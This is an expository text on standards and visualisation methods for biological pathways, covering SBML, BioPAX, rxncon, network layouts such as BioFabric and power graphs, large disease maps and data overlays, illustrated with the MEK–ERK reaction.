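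### MEK and ERK in SBML

The Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML) grew out of discussions about a "metabolic model file format" after a 1999 workshop, as Keating, Waltemath and colleagues (2020) recount in *SBML Level 3*. Its first official version appeared in March 2001.

The MEK and ERK reaction shows what an SBML file contains. Reactome's *MAP2Ks phosphorylate MAPKs*, a database entry, gives the two sites on ERK2 as the threonine at position 185 and the tyrosine at position 187. Stripped of its tags, an SBML record of the reaction could look like this, with "PP" for two phosphate groups:

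```
compartment   cytosol
species       ERK2, ERK2_PP, MEK1_PP, ATP, ADP
parameter     k
reaction      MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2
  reactants   ERK2, 2 ATP
  products    ERK2_PP, 2 ADP
  modifier    MEK1_PP
  rate law    k × MEK1_PP × ERK2
```

The reaction uses up the reactants and makes the products, while the modifier affects the rate and stays unchanged. This version treats the two phosphorylations as one step and assumes that ATP never runs short, so ATP is missing from the rate law. From the record, a simulation program can write the equations itself:

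rate of change of ERK2_PP = k × MEK1_PP × ERK2

rate of change of ERK2 = −k × MEK1_PP × ERK2

The reactions can't be recovered from the equations with certainty. The same two equations would describe a cell that destroys ERK2 and separately makes ERK2_PP from something else at the same rate. *From FAIR to CURE*, a set of guidelines for modellers, warns that publishing a pathway only as equations loses the structure of its network or makes it hard to reconstruct. This also makes it hard to search a collection of models for similar pathways.

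SBML's developers deliberately left out instructions for running the model. One researcher can solve the equations above, and another can use the same file to simulate random encounters between individual molecules. A companion format, SED-ML, describes the simulation procedure. The rate law is optional, so a file can also hold a pathway whose rates nobody knows. According to Keating and colleagues, the format is defined precisely enough that many simulation programs produce equivalent results on more than 1,200 test cases.

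Core SBML doesn't record that ERK2 and ERK2_PP are forms of one protein, so a program treats them as two species with similar names. An optional package can describe a protein's sites and states, and other packages cover different types of model, including Boolean ones.

### The same reaction in BioPAX

BioPAX (Biological Pathway Exchange) instead addresses the exchange of data between pathway databases. Demir, Cary and colleagues (2010), in *The BioPAX community standard for pathway data sharing*, report that the number of online resources for pathways and molecular interactions rose from 190 in 2006 to 325 in 2010. Most had their own format. Ten such databases would need 90 one-way translators to exchange data directly. With a shared format they need only 20, because each database needs one translator to import data and one to export it.

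Following the pattern of the example that Demir and colleagues give for another kinase, a BioPAX record of the reaction could be:

```
ERK2_ref     ProteinReference      UniProt P28482
MEK1_ref     ProteinReference      UniProt Q02750

ERK2         Protein               reference: ERK2_ref
                                   no phosphate at 185 or 187
ERK2_PP      Protein               reference: ERK2_ref
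                                   phosphate at 185 and 187
MEK1_PP      Protein               reference: MEK1_ref
                                   phosphate at 218 and 222

reaction1    BiochemicalReaction   left: ERK2, 2 ATP
                                   right: ERK2_PP, 2 ADP
                                   publication: Ray et al., 1988

catalysis1   Catalysis             controller: MEK1_PP
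                                   controlled: reaction1
```

Both forms of ERK2 point to the same reference, so a search for the protein finds every reaction that involves either form. The catalysis has its own record, which other records can refer to. For example, a curator could add a record stating that the drug U0126 inhibits catalysis1. Readers of the SBGN founders' Process Description map have to infer that inhibition.

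Like Kohn's notation, BioPAX has no label for an "active" protein, so curators usually have to record what makes it active, such as a phosphate group.

BioPAX has no rate laws and leaves out quantities and timing, including the timing of feedback loops, so a BioPAX file of two mutually repressing genes could not show whether they form a switch. It also doesn't standardise how to draw a pathway. *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* (Hucka, Nickerson and colleagues, 2015) recommends SBGN's Process Description for drawing pathways and conversion to SBML for quantitative analysis. Someone still has to supply the rates after the conversion.

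### Identifiers and the Systems Biology Ontology

Merging two files requires knowing which items are the same. *Improving Collaboration by Standardization Efforts in Systems Biology* (Dräger and Palsson, 2014) gives the example of one model that calls a molecule "water" and another that calls it "H₂O". The problem is worse for proteins. For example, Reactome also lists MEK1 as MAP2K1 and PRKMK1.

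Modellers can remedy this by linking each item to an entry in a public database, such as Q02750 in the protein database UniProt for MEK1. A short qualifier can state, for example, that a species in the model is the protein in the entry, or that it is a complex containing that protein. They can write the link through a redirection service so it keeps working if the database moves.

An identifier shows which molecule an item represents but not what the item does in the model. An SBML "modifier", for example, could be a catalyst or an inhibitor. The Systems Biology Ontology (SBO) provides terms for specifying this. An ontology here is a vocabulary in which each term has a definition, an identifier and a place in a hierarchy. A modeller can attach the SBO term for a catalyst to MEK1_PP and the term for phosphorylation to the reaction.

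*Model storage, exchange and integration* describes three rate laws that have the same mathematical form: Henri-Michaelis-Menten, Van Slyke and Briggs-Haldane. Each has its own SBO term because each rests on different assumptions about the enzyme, which matter if someone later wants to split the reaction into smaller steps. The ontology had 694 terms by January 2023, according to *SBOannotator*, a paper about software that assigns them.

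SBO also connects models to drawings. Every SBGN symbol has a corresponding SBO term, as Golebiewski, Bader and colleagues (2024) note in *Specifications of standards in systems and synthetic biology*. A program that finds the term for a catalyst can therefore draw the line with a circle at its end. But the terms are optional. Gebhardt, Touré and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring the evolution of biochemical models at the network level* that 322 of the 640 curated models in the 2017 release of BioModels, a public collection, had any SBO terms.

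### Where the positions and colours go

SBML has two optional packages for storing the drawing, so a mapmaker can keep an arrangement that may have taken weeks to make. Layout stores the positions and sizes of boxes and lines, and Render stores colours, fonts and other styling. Two programs can therefore show the same arrangement in different styles, and a simulation program can ignore both packages.

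SBGN has its own file format, SBGN-ML, which describes the map as drawn. One entry might specify a rounded rectangle labelled "ERK", with its position and size, and another a catalysis line from MEK to a process. This is much better than an image because the file records the type of each glyph. However, it mixes the biological content with the geometry. If ATP appears six times on a map, the file has six ATP glyphs, and a program has to work out that they represent one pool of molecules.

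Rougny, Ostaszewski and Sagatopam (2026) wrote *momapy*, a programming library, to separate the two. It reads an SBGN or CellDesigner map and divides it into three parts:

- The model contains the biological content, such as pools of molecules, processes and influences.
- The layout contains the shapes, with their positions, sizes and colours.
- The mapping records which part of the model each shape represents.

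SBGN treats two maps as equivalent if they differ only in arrangement and colour. The momapy library lets a program compare the models without their layouts, so it can recognise two such maps as equal even though an image comparison might find almost nothing in common between them. Rougny and colleagues used it to compare all of Reactome's human pathways with one another. The library can also check quickly whether an element belongs to a large set, restyle a map to look like another editor's output, and pass the map's content to a database for searching. It handles Process Description and Activity Flow maps but not Entity Relationship maps.

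Similar comparisons were already possible for SBML models. Gebhardt and colleagues looked at a model of calcium signalling that had seven versions published between 2011 and 2017. A standard program for comparing text files reported that one version had lost a species and gained another, when only some attributes of the same species had changed. BiVeS, a program that uses SBML's structure, correctly matched the species between versions. Gebhardt and colleagues then built a viewer that draws both versions as one SBGN map, with additions in green, deletions in red and alterations in yellow.

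Models can still be hard to compare when they are stored apart from their layout. Demir and colleagues point out that one source may record the protein hRas where another records the whole Ras family. The two models would differ even if both curators had read the same paper, and a person would have to decide whether the models disagree.

### rxncon: what can happen and when

SBML and BioPAX both list a protein's forms, so a complete record of a signalling network can suffer the same combinatorial explosion as a process diagram. *A framework for mapping, visualisation and automatic model creation of signal-transduction networks* (Tiger, Krause and colleagues, 2012) describes rxncon, a text format and program designed to avoid this. Kitano, who had introduced process diagrams, was a co-author.

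A curator begins with a list of what can happen. Each row gives two components and one change, such as a single bond or a phosphate group at a single site. The phosphorylation of ERK2 therefore takes two rows:

1. MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2 at position 185.
2. MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2 at position 187.

The curator then makes a list of when each reaction can happen. In this example, both reactions require phosphate groups at positions 218 and 222 of MEK1. The entries in this list are contingencies, as in Kohn's notation, and there are six symbols for them:

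| Symbol | Effect of a state on a reaction | What happens in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| ! | Required | The reaction occurs only in that state |
| K+ | Speeds it up | Separate rates with and without the state |
| 0 | No effect | Nothing changes |
| K− | Slows it down | Separate rates with and without the state |
| x | Prevents it | The reaction occurs only without that state |
| ? | Not known | Nothing changes |

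If an effect depends on a combination of states, as when several proteins must assemble first, the curator joins the states with AND or OR.

The program combines the lists into a table called a contingency matrix, with a row for each reaction and a column for each state. One cell gives the effect of a phosphate group at position 187 on phosphorylation at position 185. The cell contains "?" by default, and the curator changes it to "0" if an experiment shows no effect. Most pathway maps have no line in either case, so an unknown effect looks the same as one shown to be absent.

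Each row corresponds to something an experiment can show. Biologists often know that a kinase phosphorylates a certain site without knowing what else was attached to the protein at the time. In a process diagram, the mapmaker must still choose a complete state for the protein, while rxncon records only what the experiment found.

Tiger and colleagues tested the format on the MAP kinase network of baker's yeast, which they described with 84 components, 222 reactions and 181 states. When they tried to list every complete form of the molecules with another program, the first three rounds produced 207, 1,524 and 372,097 forms, and they stopped there. Most of the matrix cells that could hold an effect contained "?". The network had 68 known phosphorylation reactions but only 16 that remove phosphate groups. Real cells must reverse many more phosphorylations than that, which suggests that biologists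 have yet to identify some of the reactions that do so.

### Several drawings from one record

rxncon can generate several diagrams and a simulation file from the same two lists. The simplest diagram, the reaction graph, has a node for each component and a line for each reaction. A condensed version closely resembles SBGN's Activity Flow. It stays readable for large networks but leaves out the contingencies, so a reader can see that MEK1 acts on ERK2 but not that MEK1 needs its own phosphate groups first.

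Process Description handles unknowns worst, because its maps get more complicated as the unknowns increase, whereas the lists get shorter. Tiger and colleagues left the formation of complexes out of their yeast map to keep it manageable. Even then, they often didn't know which phosphorylated form of a kinase was the active one, so they drew a single arrow from a box around all the candidates and admitted that this simplification had no experimental support.

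Entity Relationship diagrams suit the format better because they keep reactions and contingencies separate, but the order of events is hard to trace in a large network. Tiger and colleagues therefore introduced the regulatory graph, which lets a reader follow a signal from one end of the network to the other. Its nodes are reactions and states. An arrow from a reaction to a state means the reaction produces or removes the state, and an arrow from a state to a reaction represents a contingency.

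This graph omits one distinction in the record, although they describe it as a complete picture. It has arrows only for "!", "K+", "K−" and "x". Both "0" (no effect) and "?" (not known) appear as a missing arrow, so they can be told apart only in the matrix.

The simulation also loses the difference between an unknown effect and no effect. The program turns each reaction into a rule like those Blinov's group proposed, and splits the rule in two for each state that speeds the reaction up or slows it down. It doesn't split the rule for an unknown effect, so it treats that state as if someone had shown it had no effect. This is a practical default, but a modeller who gets a strange result should check the question marks first. The yeast model ran in a simulator that doesn't need to list every form in advance. The model's rate constants were placeholders, so the run showed that the conversion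 works but not how yeast behaves.

### The price of a stored model

Entering this information takes manual work. For the yeast map, Tiger and colleagues worked from primary research papers, judged the evidence for each entry and attached references. They excluded almost all genetic data because the effects might be indirect. Software can add general SBO terms to a model automatically, but *SBOannotator* describes assigning precise terms to reactions as laborious.

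Information also disappears in conversion. If a modeller exported the SBML record of MEK1 and ERK2 to BioPAX and back, the rate law would be lost. *BioPAX in 2024* (Beust, Becker and colleagues, 2024) examined BioPAX files from five pathway databases and found that only Reactome and PathBank used the format's feature for recording the order of steps. Information can be missing from a BioPAX file because the original database never had it, the converter dropped it, or BioPAX has no place for it. Beust and colleagues could not tell from the files whether missing information had been absent from the start or lost in conversion.

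The protein identifiers were more reliable. In Reactome, HumanCyc and PathBank, more than 85% of protein records led to a UniProt entry. But the database's name was spelled "UniProt" in Reactome's export and "uniprot" in others, so a simple query could miss half of what it should find. The available validator checks whether a file follows the format's syntax, not whether the biology makes sense.

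A complete record can also be too detailed to read. Reactome's pathway for signalling from the receptor EGFR became a graph of 323 nodes and 576 edges in BioPAX, even after Beust and colleagues left out references, comments and several other properties. Their procedure reduced it to 16 nodes and 21 edges showing the order of the main reactions. They consider BioPAX successful at its original task but report that its use remains very limited, partly because searching the files takes programming skills.

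Automatic drawing remains a weakness. Demir and colleagues called it challenging to generate biologically intuitive diagrams from BioPAX data. Gebhardt and colleagues had to write extra code to stop arrowheads from disappearing under boxes and parallel lines from covering each other, and they still let users drag nodes into place because layout algorithms are limited. These are the developers' judgements, not results from tests with readers, but they fit mapmakers' habit of finishing large maps by hand. A stored layout preserves that manual work only while the content stays much the same. Tiger and colleagues note that merging two networks typically requires rearranging the drawing and re-estimating the rate constants.

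## Networks too large to read: hairballs and giant disease maps

Curators choose every reaction that goes into a pathway record. Around 2000, biologists began running experiments that test thousands of proteins for binding, and these produced networks that nobody had selected or arranged.

### How experiments produce hairballs

In one such experiment, the pull-down assay, researchers tag a protein called the bait and use it to capture whatever binds to it, directly or through other proteins. This identifies a group, so the researchers still have to decide which pairs to record as edges. *Unraveling Protein Networks with Power Graph Analysis* (Royer, Reimann and colleagues, 2008) describes two conventions. The spoke model links the bait to each of the others, which gives n − 1 edges for n proteins. The matrix model links every protein to every other, which gives n(n − 1)/2. A group of 20 proteins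 adds 19 edges to the network under the spoke model and 190 under the matrix model. The true number of physical contacts is probably between the two.

Databases pool thousands of such results. Pastrello, Otasek and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Data Mining of Biological Networks*, mention a network for the worm *C. elegans* with 7,060 proteins and 57,224 interactions. Longabaugh (2012), in *Combing the hairball with BioFabric*, begins with a smaller yeast network of just over 3,000 nodes and about 6,800 edges. Each edge represents a protein binding to another protein or to DNA.

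Drawing programs often place nodes with a force-directed layout. The program treats each edge as a spring that pulls two nodes together, and makes all nodes repel one another. It moves the nodes a little at a time until the forces roughly balance. In a small, sparse network, this puts linked molecules side by side and spreads unrelated groups apart.

The yeast network has only about 4.5 edges per node on average, but a few proteins have far more. Most proteins are therefore a few steps away from most others, and the springs pull them all towards the same place. A protein may have hundreds of others within three steps, and a flat page doesn't have room to put them all nearby. The drawing becomes a hairball, so dense that nobody can follow individual connections. Pastrello and colleagues got one by default from a network of only 219 nodes and 1,195 edges.

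Longabaugh blames hairballs on drawing nodes as points. All of a protein's edges converge on one spot, and where several spots overlap, readers can't tell which edge ends where. An edge may also run behind an unrelated node. The huge number of meaningless edge crossings makes the lines hard to follow. Each new edge will probably run over something already on the page, so adding data makes the rest of the picture harder to read.

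One remedy is to draw only part of the network. *NetworkAnalyst 3.0*, a paper about a program for analysing gene activity, describes several ways to trim a network, such as extracting a minimal subnetwork that connects the user's genes of interest. This helps researchers who already have a list of genes, but it doesn't show how the whole network is organised.

### BioFabric

Longabaugh's own solution, a program called BioFabric, draws each node as a horizontal line in its own row and each edge as a vertical line in its own column. The edge ends in a small square on each of the two rows it connects. Edges never overlap, and adding one only makes the drawing wider.

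The default layout first assigns the rows and then the columns:

1. The node with the most edges gets the first row.
2. Its neighbours get the next rows, starting with the one that has the most edges.
3. The program moves down a row and does the same for any neighbours of that node that don't have a row yet. If it runs out of neighbours, it starts again with the most connected node left.
4. Once every node has a row, the program returns to the top and gives the first node's edges the first columns, shortest edge first. It repeats this for each row, skipping edges that already have a column.

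Suppose a small network links ERK to Raf, MEK and FRS2α, and Raf to MEK and Ras. ERK and Raf tie with three edges each, so ERK goes first alphabetically:

```
          1   2   3   4   5
ERK       ■───■───■
Raf       ■───┼───┼───■───■
MEK           ■───┼───■   │
FRS2α             ■       │
Ras                       ■
```

ERK's edges form a small staircase, which Longabaugh calls an edge wedge. Two proteins with the same partners have similar wedges. A second layout puts such proteins in neighbouring rows so that they are easier to compare. In a network of over 10,000 human proteins, long runs of rows with similar wedges represented proteins of the ribosome, which builds other proteins, or of the enzymes that make RNA.

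BioFabric can also place several networks side by side. Longabaugh combined five analyses of gene activity in a brain cancer, one for each of four subtypes and one for all of them together. In a close-up of the gene *CD44*, four of the five wedges were prominent, but the one for the mesenchymal subtype had only six edges. Biologists already knew that *CD44* is unusually active in that subtype, and Longabaugh suggests that if its activity is high in every patient with it, it varies too little to correlate with anything else.

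The drawings take up a lot of space. At a millimetre per line, the yeast network would be 3 metres high and nearly 7 metres wide, so users have to scroll and magnify. The brain cancer network had a million edges, each drawn twice so that both genes it connected had a complete wedge. The drawing was 400 times as wide as it was high, and Longabaugh concedes that the full view showed little.

Paths are also harder to follow. To trace the signal from Ras to ERK in the small drawing, a reader must go up column 5 to Raf, left to column 4, down to MEK, left to column 2 and up to ERK. Longabaugh acknowledges that paths and cycles can be harder to spot than in an ordinary drawing, and that BioFabric lacks the rich symbols of pathway maps. He suggests letting users switch between BioFabric and an ordinary drawing.

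Longabaugh supported the method with case studies, not tests on readers, and later assessments are less optimistic about the size of network it suits. *Multivariate Network Visualization Techniques*, a companion website to a survey of the field, advises against BioFabric for graphs of more than 100 nodes and for tasks involving neighbours, paths or clusters. Edge order also affects which patterns are visible. In *Quality Metrics and Reordering Strategies for Revealing Patterns in BioFabric Visualizations*, Fuchs, Frings and colleagues (2024) drew the same artificial data with a random edge order, which showed no structure, and with their own, which revealed three staircases and a path.

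### Hive plots

A hive plot still draws nodes as points but positions them by rule. The person making it sorts the nodes into a few groups, gives each group a straight axis radiating from the centre, and orders the nodes along each axis by some property. Edges run between the axes. For the yeast network, one axis could hold the proteins that bind to DNA, another the genes they bind to, and a third all the other proteins, with the nodes on each axis ordered by their number of edges.

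Diessler, Jan and colleagues (2018), in *A systems genetics resource and analysis of sleep regulation in the mouse*, chose hive plots because they found hairballs "hardly interpretable" and difficult to reproduce, since their appearance depended heavily on the layout program. Each hive plot covers one mouse trait and has separate axes for metabolites, genes active in the brain's cortex and genes active in the liver. The researchers kept some mice awake for six hours when they would normally sleep. The molecules whose levels fell most in response are nearest the centre, and those whose levels rose most are at the outer ends. Red edges show positive correlations and blue edges negative ones.

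A reader can therefore learn something from a node's position, and can compare two plots that follow the same rules. A single edge is still hard to follow when thousands of others run between the same two axes. Diessler and colleagues kept the number of edges down by including only molecules strongly correlated with the trait. The plot also needs sensible groups, and a different grouping would give a different picture. *Temporally restricted activation of IFNβ signaling underlies response to immune checkpoint therapy*, a study of cancer treatment in mice, uses four axes, chosen so that the links of interest would fall in one quadrant. Both studies show that hive plots can present a result, but neither compares how well readers understand hive plots and other drawings.

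### Adjacency matrices

An adjacency matrix is a grid with one row and one column for each node. A mark where row A meets column B means that A and B interact. Nothing can cross or overlap, and a reader can check any pair by looking at one cell.

The matrix for the yeast network would have about 9 million cells. Each undirected edge fills two of them, so only about 0.15% would contain a mark. Longabaugh objects to matrices for large biological networks because most of these networks are sparse, so their matrices are mostly empty, and because a dot is much less noticeable than a line.

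The order of the rows determines which patterns are visible. *PathwayMatrix* (Dang, Murray and Forbes, 2015) describes a program that starts with a random protein and repeatedly adds the most similar one left. It calculates the difference between two proteins as the number of relations with other proteins that only one of them has, minus the number they share multiplied by a weight the user sets. The program can also merge proteins with identical relations into one row. In a pathway with 294 proteins and 31,866 relations, it merged 27 proteins, including all the nucleoporins, which form the channels into the cell's nucleus.

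Dang and colleagues had to break each reaction into pairs to show it in a matrix. They warn that proteins may then appear to interact all at once when they meet in separate stages. Paths are also awkward to trace, because each step requires finding a new row. According to *Open source libraries and frameworks for biological data visualisation*, a guide for developers, matrices work well for dense graphs but are ill-suited to pathways.

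Dang and colleagues evaluated their program by interviewing experts, who liked it. The evidence for matrices in general is stronger. *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (2017) builds on a controlled experiment by Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, in which readers did better with matrices on most tasks once a graph had more than twenty nodes. But those readers found paths more easily in ordinary node-link drawings, and finding paths is much of what biologists want to do with a pathway map.

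### Power graphs

Royer and colleagues introduced power graphs, which use fewer lines by grouping nodes that have the same partners. MEK1 and MEK2 each act on both ERK1 and ERK2, which takes four edges in an ordinary drawing. A power graph puts the two MEKs in one box and the two ERKs in another, and joins the boxes with a single line to show that everything in one box interacts with everything in the other. A line from a box to itself means that all its members interact with one another. A reader can recover every original edge from a power graph, but generally not from a supernode in an attribution graph, because the supernode's features may have different connections.

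The program groups proteins by the share of partners they have in common. For the enzyme casein kinase II and its neighbours, it reduced 80 edges to 30. It also put the enzyme's two catalytic parts in one box and its two regulatory parts in another, without any information about what the parts do.

Another drawing exposed a likely problem in the data. Yeast has pairs of identical or nearly identical histones, the proteins that package DNA. But the power graph put the members of several pairs in different boxes because their recorded partners differed. Royer and colleagues suspected that some interactions were missing or false, and suggested that the tag used in the experiment might have reduced the production of some histones.

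Power graphs removed an average of 56% of the edges across 13 protein networks. They removed 49% from a yeast network with 2,708 nodes and 7,123 edges, which is similar in size to Longabaugh's. That still leaves about 3,600 lines and many nested boxes, and Longabaugh points out that the remaining lines have all the same problems as before. Errors in the data also break up the groups. If an experiment missed the link between MEK2 and ERK1, the drawing would need two lines instead of one, and the MEKs would no longer share a box.

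Royer and colleagues demonstrated the method on five examples but did not time readers. Two other studies offer some experimental support for the general idea. Dunne and Shneiderman, in *Motif Simplification*, replaced common patterns in ordinary network drawings with compact symbols and found this effective in a controlled study of 36 people. Fuchs, Dunne and colleagues (2025), in *Motif Simplification for BioFabric Network Visualizations*, did the same for BioFabric, and users generally performed better with the compressed drawings.

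Wulms, Meulemans and Speckmann (2026), in *Unfolding Ordered Matrices into BioFabric Motifs*, note that those compressed drawings had needed manual adjustment. Their program arranges the drawings automatically by first finding patterns in a well-ordered matrix. It easily handles graphs of up to 250 nodes, but the yeast network is twelve times that size.

### Giant maps drawn by hand

All of these methods start from a list of pairs. Other groups have built very large maps by hand that include the states and reactions such a list omits. *Atlas of Cancer Signalling Network* (Kuperstein, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) describes one that covers normal cell processes that often go wrong in cancer. At the time, the map had 2,371 proteins, 4,826 reactions and 5,975 molecular species, with each state and complex counted as a separate species. Its curators cited 2,919 articles.

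The atlas has three levels. A global map contains five maps of biological processes, such as DNA repair, which together contain 52 modules. Kuperstein and colleagues compare the five maps to continents and the modules to countries. They used reviews to set the borders of each map and existing pathway databases to outline the modules. They then added details from recent papers, each supported by at least two independent investigations.

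The curators also arranged the maps to reflect the biology. They drew the cell cycle as a circle through its four phases. On the DNA repair map, the cell cycle is at the top, the repair pathways are at the bottom, and the checkpoints that coordinate them are in between. This layout helps readers remember where things are, even though most positions have no meaning in SBGN.

Even at this size, the atlas is incomplete. It included 87 of the 138 genes on one list of cancer drivers and 150 of the 488 on a broader list. Sompairac, Modamio and colleagues later enlarged it by joining it to a map of human metabolism (*Metabolic and signalling network maps integration*, 2019).

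The rheumatoid arthritis map is about a tenth of the size. *RA-map* (2020) contains 506 species, about 450 reactions and eight cellular outcomes, based on 353 papers. Singh, Kalliolias and colleagues started from a 2010 map that drew on 28 studies, and removed many items that were not specific to the disease or lacked good evidence. The new map is laid out in the shape of a cell, so a reader can follow signals from the outside to the nucleus. It combines findings from several cell types and tissues, which users can highlight separately.

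### Semantic zooming

Shrinking an ordinary image of a map makes its labels illegible. Semantic zooming instead changes what the map shows at each scale, as online street maps do. Kondratova and colleagues, who work on the cancer atlas, require every detail visible at a given zoom level to be readable.

In *Knowledge Formalization and High-Throughput Data Visualization Using Signaling Network Maps*, an earlier version of their guide, they describe four levels for the DNA repair map:

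1. Coloured areas show the modules.
2. The well-established pathways appear.
3. The other molecules and reactions appear, without their names.
4. Everything is visible, including the names.

Someone has to decide what to remove from each level. For the second level, the curators keep only the parts of their map that match pathways in other databases. This is a reasonable way to choose what is important, but it hides recent findings, a main reason to consult the atlas, until the reader zooms in.

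Zooming in doesn't help when a module's members are far apart on the global map. The curators therefore also draw each module as a separate map with its own layout. This makes the module easier to read, but a user who has learned where a protein is on the global map has to find it again on the module's map.

### Reference works that nobody can take in

Readers may well complain that a drawing of 4,826 reactions is too much to take in, much as Nicholson's students did about a metabolic wall chart. Kuperstein and colleagues call the atlas's richness a "double-edged sword" because its density makes it difficult to navigate. *Ten simple rules to create biological network figures for communication* warns that an extremely dense network does not give an effective overview, and mentions designs that begin with a search instead of an overview.

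The curators reply that they don't expect anyone to read the whole map. Kondratova and colleagues write that such maps are meant to summarise findings from many research groups, give biologists a place to discuss them, and help analyse data. A user can search for BRCA1, a protein involved in DNA repair, and see markers everywhere it occurs. The user can then open one module to see its reactions, or highlight the protein's neighbours one step at a time.

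Kondratova and colleagues also give an example of computing on a map. They started with a large map of how cancer cells become mobile and invasive, identified the most connected molecules in each module, and used software to reduce the network to its core regulators. The resulting small model predicted combinations of genetic changes that would make colon cancer invasive.

This is a good reason to store the model, but a weaker one to draw it. A program doesn't need a layout to reduce a network, and a user could search for BRCA1 in a table. The drawing is worth the work if it helps people notice connections they weren't looking for, or return to a place they remember. Curators also have to keep it up to date, and Kondratova and colleagues list the fact that signalling maps go out of date quickly as one of their main problems. They rely on users to post corrections on a blog, and map managers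 check these corrections along with new papers.

There is little evidence about how well people find their way around these maps. No one seems to have published a study timing biologists as they answer questions with and without semantic zooming, and figures on how many people use the maps are hard to find. While building their map, Singh and colleagues asked experienced biologists and computational scientists to review its layout and content. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether a newcomer would find anything, because the reviewers already know the disease.

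## Showing experimental measurements on pathway maps

A pathway map shows how molecules can act on one another, but not how much of each one a particular cell contains. In the 1990s biologists began to use microarrays, chips that measure the RNA from thousands of genes at once, and to show the results on pathway maps. *Finding the Right Questions*, a paper on exploring data with pathways, gives the example of DeRisi and colleagues, who marked changes in yeast RNA on a map of carbon and energy metabolism. Their drawing showed how yeast reorganises its metabolism when its sugar runs out.

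A map with measurements added is called an overlay. In the simplest kind, the colour of each node represents a gene's expression, or how actively the cell uses the gene. Biologists usually estimate expression from the amount of RNA.

### From GenMAPP to online maps

GenMAPP, a free program released in 2001, let biologists make overlays without programming. The user imports a table of measurements and sets colour rules, and the program colours the gene boxes. *GenMAPP 2* (Salomonis, Hanspers and colleagues, 2007) reports that the program had more than 15,000 registrations by 2007. Only the boxes are linked to data. The arrows are just illustrations, so the program has no record of which gene acts on which.

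KEGG Mapper, which colours KEGG's own hand-drawn maps, remains one of the most widely used options. However, *metaKEGG*, a paper about a newer tool, notes that KEGG Mapper's overlays are mostly static and can't combine several types of data. *Pathview* (Luo and Brouwer, 2013) describes a program that downloads a KEGG map, matches the user's data to it and colours it automatically, so a researcher can produce many overlays in one run. *Glycolytic heterogeneity drives metabolic-targeted therapy in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, a 2026 cancer study, used Pathview to show proteins and metabolites on three metabolic maps.

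Escher runs in a web browser and can also show fluxes, the rates at which reactions convert one substance into another. Reactome and MINERVA, a platform for putting disease maps online, also let users colour maps with their own data.

### Matching measurements to nodes

The first step is to match each row of the data to a node on the map. The map and the data may use different names for the same gene or protein. For example, the protein labeled TRAIL on KEGG's map of cell death is listed as TNFSF10 in many datasets. Pathview can translate 12 types of gene or protein identifier and 21 types of metabolite identifier into KEGG's own.

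Matching is harder for a species that has no maps. Salomonis and colleagues converted GenMAPP's 109 human maps by replacing each human gene with its counterpart in another species, and kept a map if at least half of its genes had counterparts. This produced 94 maps for dogs but only 19 for zebrafish. They warn that these maps are translations of human pathways. A coloured node on a dog map shows a measurement from a dog, but the arrows around it are still based on human biology.

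### Three genes in one node

A node often stands for several genes, and the program has to turn their measurements into one colour. Suppose a node stands for three related genes whose log2 changes are +2, −2 and 0. The first gene's expression has quadrupled, the second's has fallen to a quarter and the third's hasn't changed. If the program averages these values, it gets zero and gives the node the same colour as one whose genes didn't change.

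There are at least two better ways to draw it:

- **Divide the node into three cells**, coloured red, blue and white. If the cells have a fixed order, the reader can also see which gene rose and which fell.
- **Keep the average colour and add a bar for the spread.** The standard deviation of the three changes is about 1.6, compared with zero for a node whose genes all stayed the same.

Cells are more informative but soon become too small. *enRoute* (Partl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) describes a node on KEGG's map of vitamin A metabolism that stands for 16 genes, although its label names only one. The enRoute program uses the spread bar, which doesn't show whether the variation is between genes or between samples. Users can therefore select a path through the map and see it in a second view, with a separate row of data for each gene.

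In one dataset, these rows showed that a family of drug-processing genes was expressed uniformly across normal livers, but that liver cancers fell into a low-expression group and a high-expression group. Three laboratory models of the disease resembled only the low group. Averaging all the cancers would have hidden the two groups.

Another approach is to summarise the genes according to what they do. King, Dräger and colleagues (2015), in *Escher*, add the values of genes whose enzymes can replace each other. If a reaction needs all the proteins in a complex, Escher can take the minimum instead. It does this for each condition separately and then compares the two results. If each of the three genes starts at 100 units, the same data can give very different colours:

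| Summary | Before | After | log2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the log2 changes | | | 0 |
| Sum, for interchangeable enzymes | 300 | 525 | +0.81 |
| Minimum, for parts of one complex | 100 | 25 | −2 |

The combined value also depends on the genes' starting amounts. If the gene that falls starts at 1,000 units and the other two at 10, the sum drops from 1,020 to 300, a log2 change of −1.77. A legend should therefore explain how the program combined the genes' values as well as what the colours mean.

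A gene can also have several measurements, because a microarray may test its RNA in more than one place. GenMAPP 2 draws a dashed border around the box for such a gene. The centre of the box shows the most common result and the rim shows the second most common.

### Colours and missing values

SBGN assigns no meaning to colour, so maps can use it to show data. Partl and colleagues use blue for a decrease, white for no change and red for an increase. White is a natural neutral point, and readers with red-green colour blindness can tell blue from red but cannot distinguish the ends of the common red-black-green scale. But people judge length more accurately than colour, so Partl and colleagues use bar charts for numerical data in the detailed view.

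GenMAPP uses thresholds instead of a continuous scale. *Gene expression profile in functioning and non-functioning nodules of autonomous multinodular goiter*, a study of thyroid disease, coloured genes red if their expression had risen at least 2.8-fold. It coloured them pink if a smaller increase passed a statistical test and the low estimate of the increase was at least 7%. A 2.7-fold increase would therefore have the same colour as a much smaller one, but a different colour from a 2.8-fold increase.

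Different types of data may need different scales. Enjalbert, Jourdan and Portais (2011), in *Intuitive Visualization and Analysis of Multi-Omics Data and Application to Escherichia coli*, gave RNA, proteins, metabolites and fluxes separate scales, with blue reserved for reactions that had reversed direction. They compared fast-growing and slow-growing bacteria. Glycolysis was faster in the fast-growing cells, but its flux appeared in yellow, meaning no change, because the data gave each flux relative to how quickly the cells took up glucose.

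A missing value also needs its own appearance, because a gene that nobody measured may have changed a great deal. Enjalbert and colleagues use grey, and enRoute adds a small rectangle to the corner of the node. *A MATLAB tool for pathway enrichment using a topology-based pathway regulation score* describes a program that uses green both for genes whose expression is unchanged and for genes the cell doesn't use. A reader might conclude that a pathway is working normally when the cell lacks some of its parts.

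### What users need from an overlay

Many experiments take measurements at several time points. A program can colour the map for one time point and let the user move through the rest with a slider, or put a small chart of all the time points in each node. Saraiya, Lee and North (2005) tested both designs in *Visualization of graphs with associated timeseries data* by measuring how quickly and accurately people completed set tasks.

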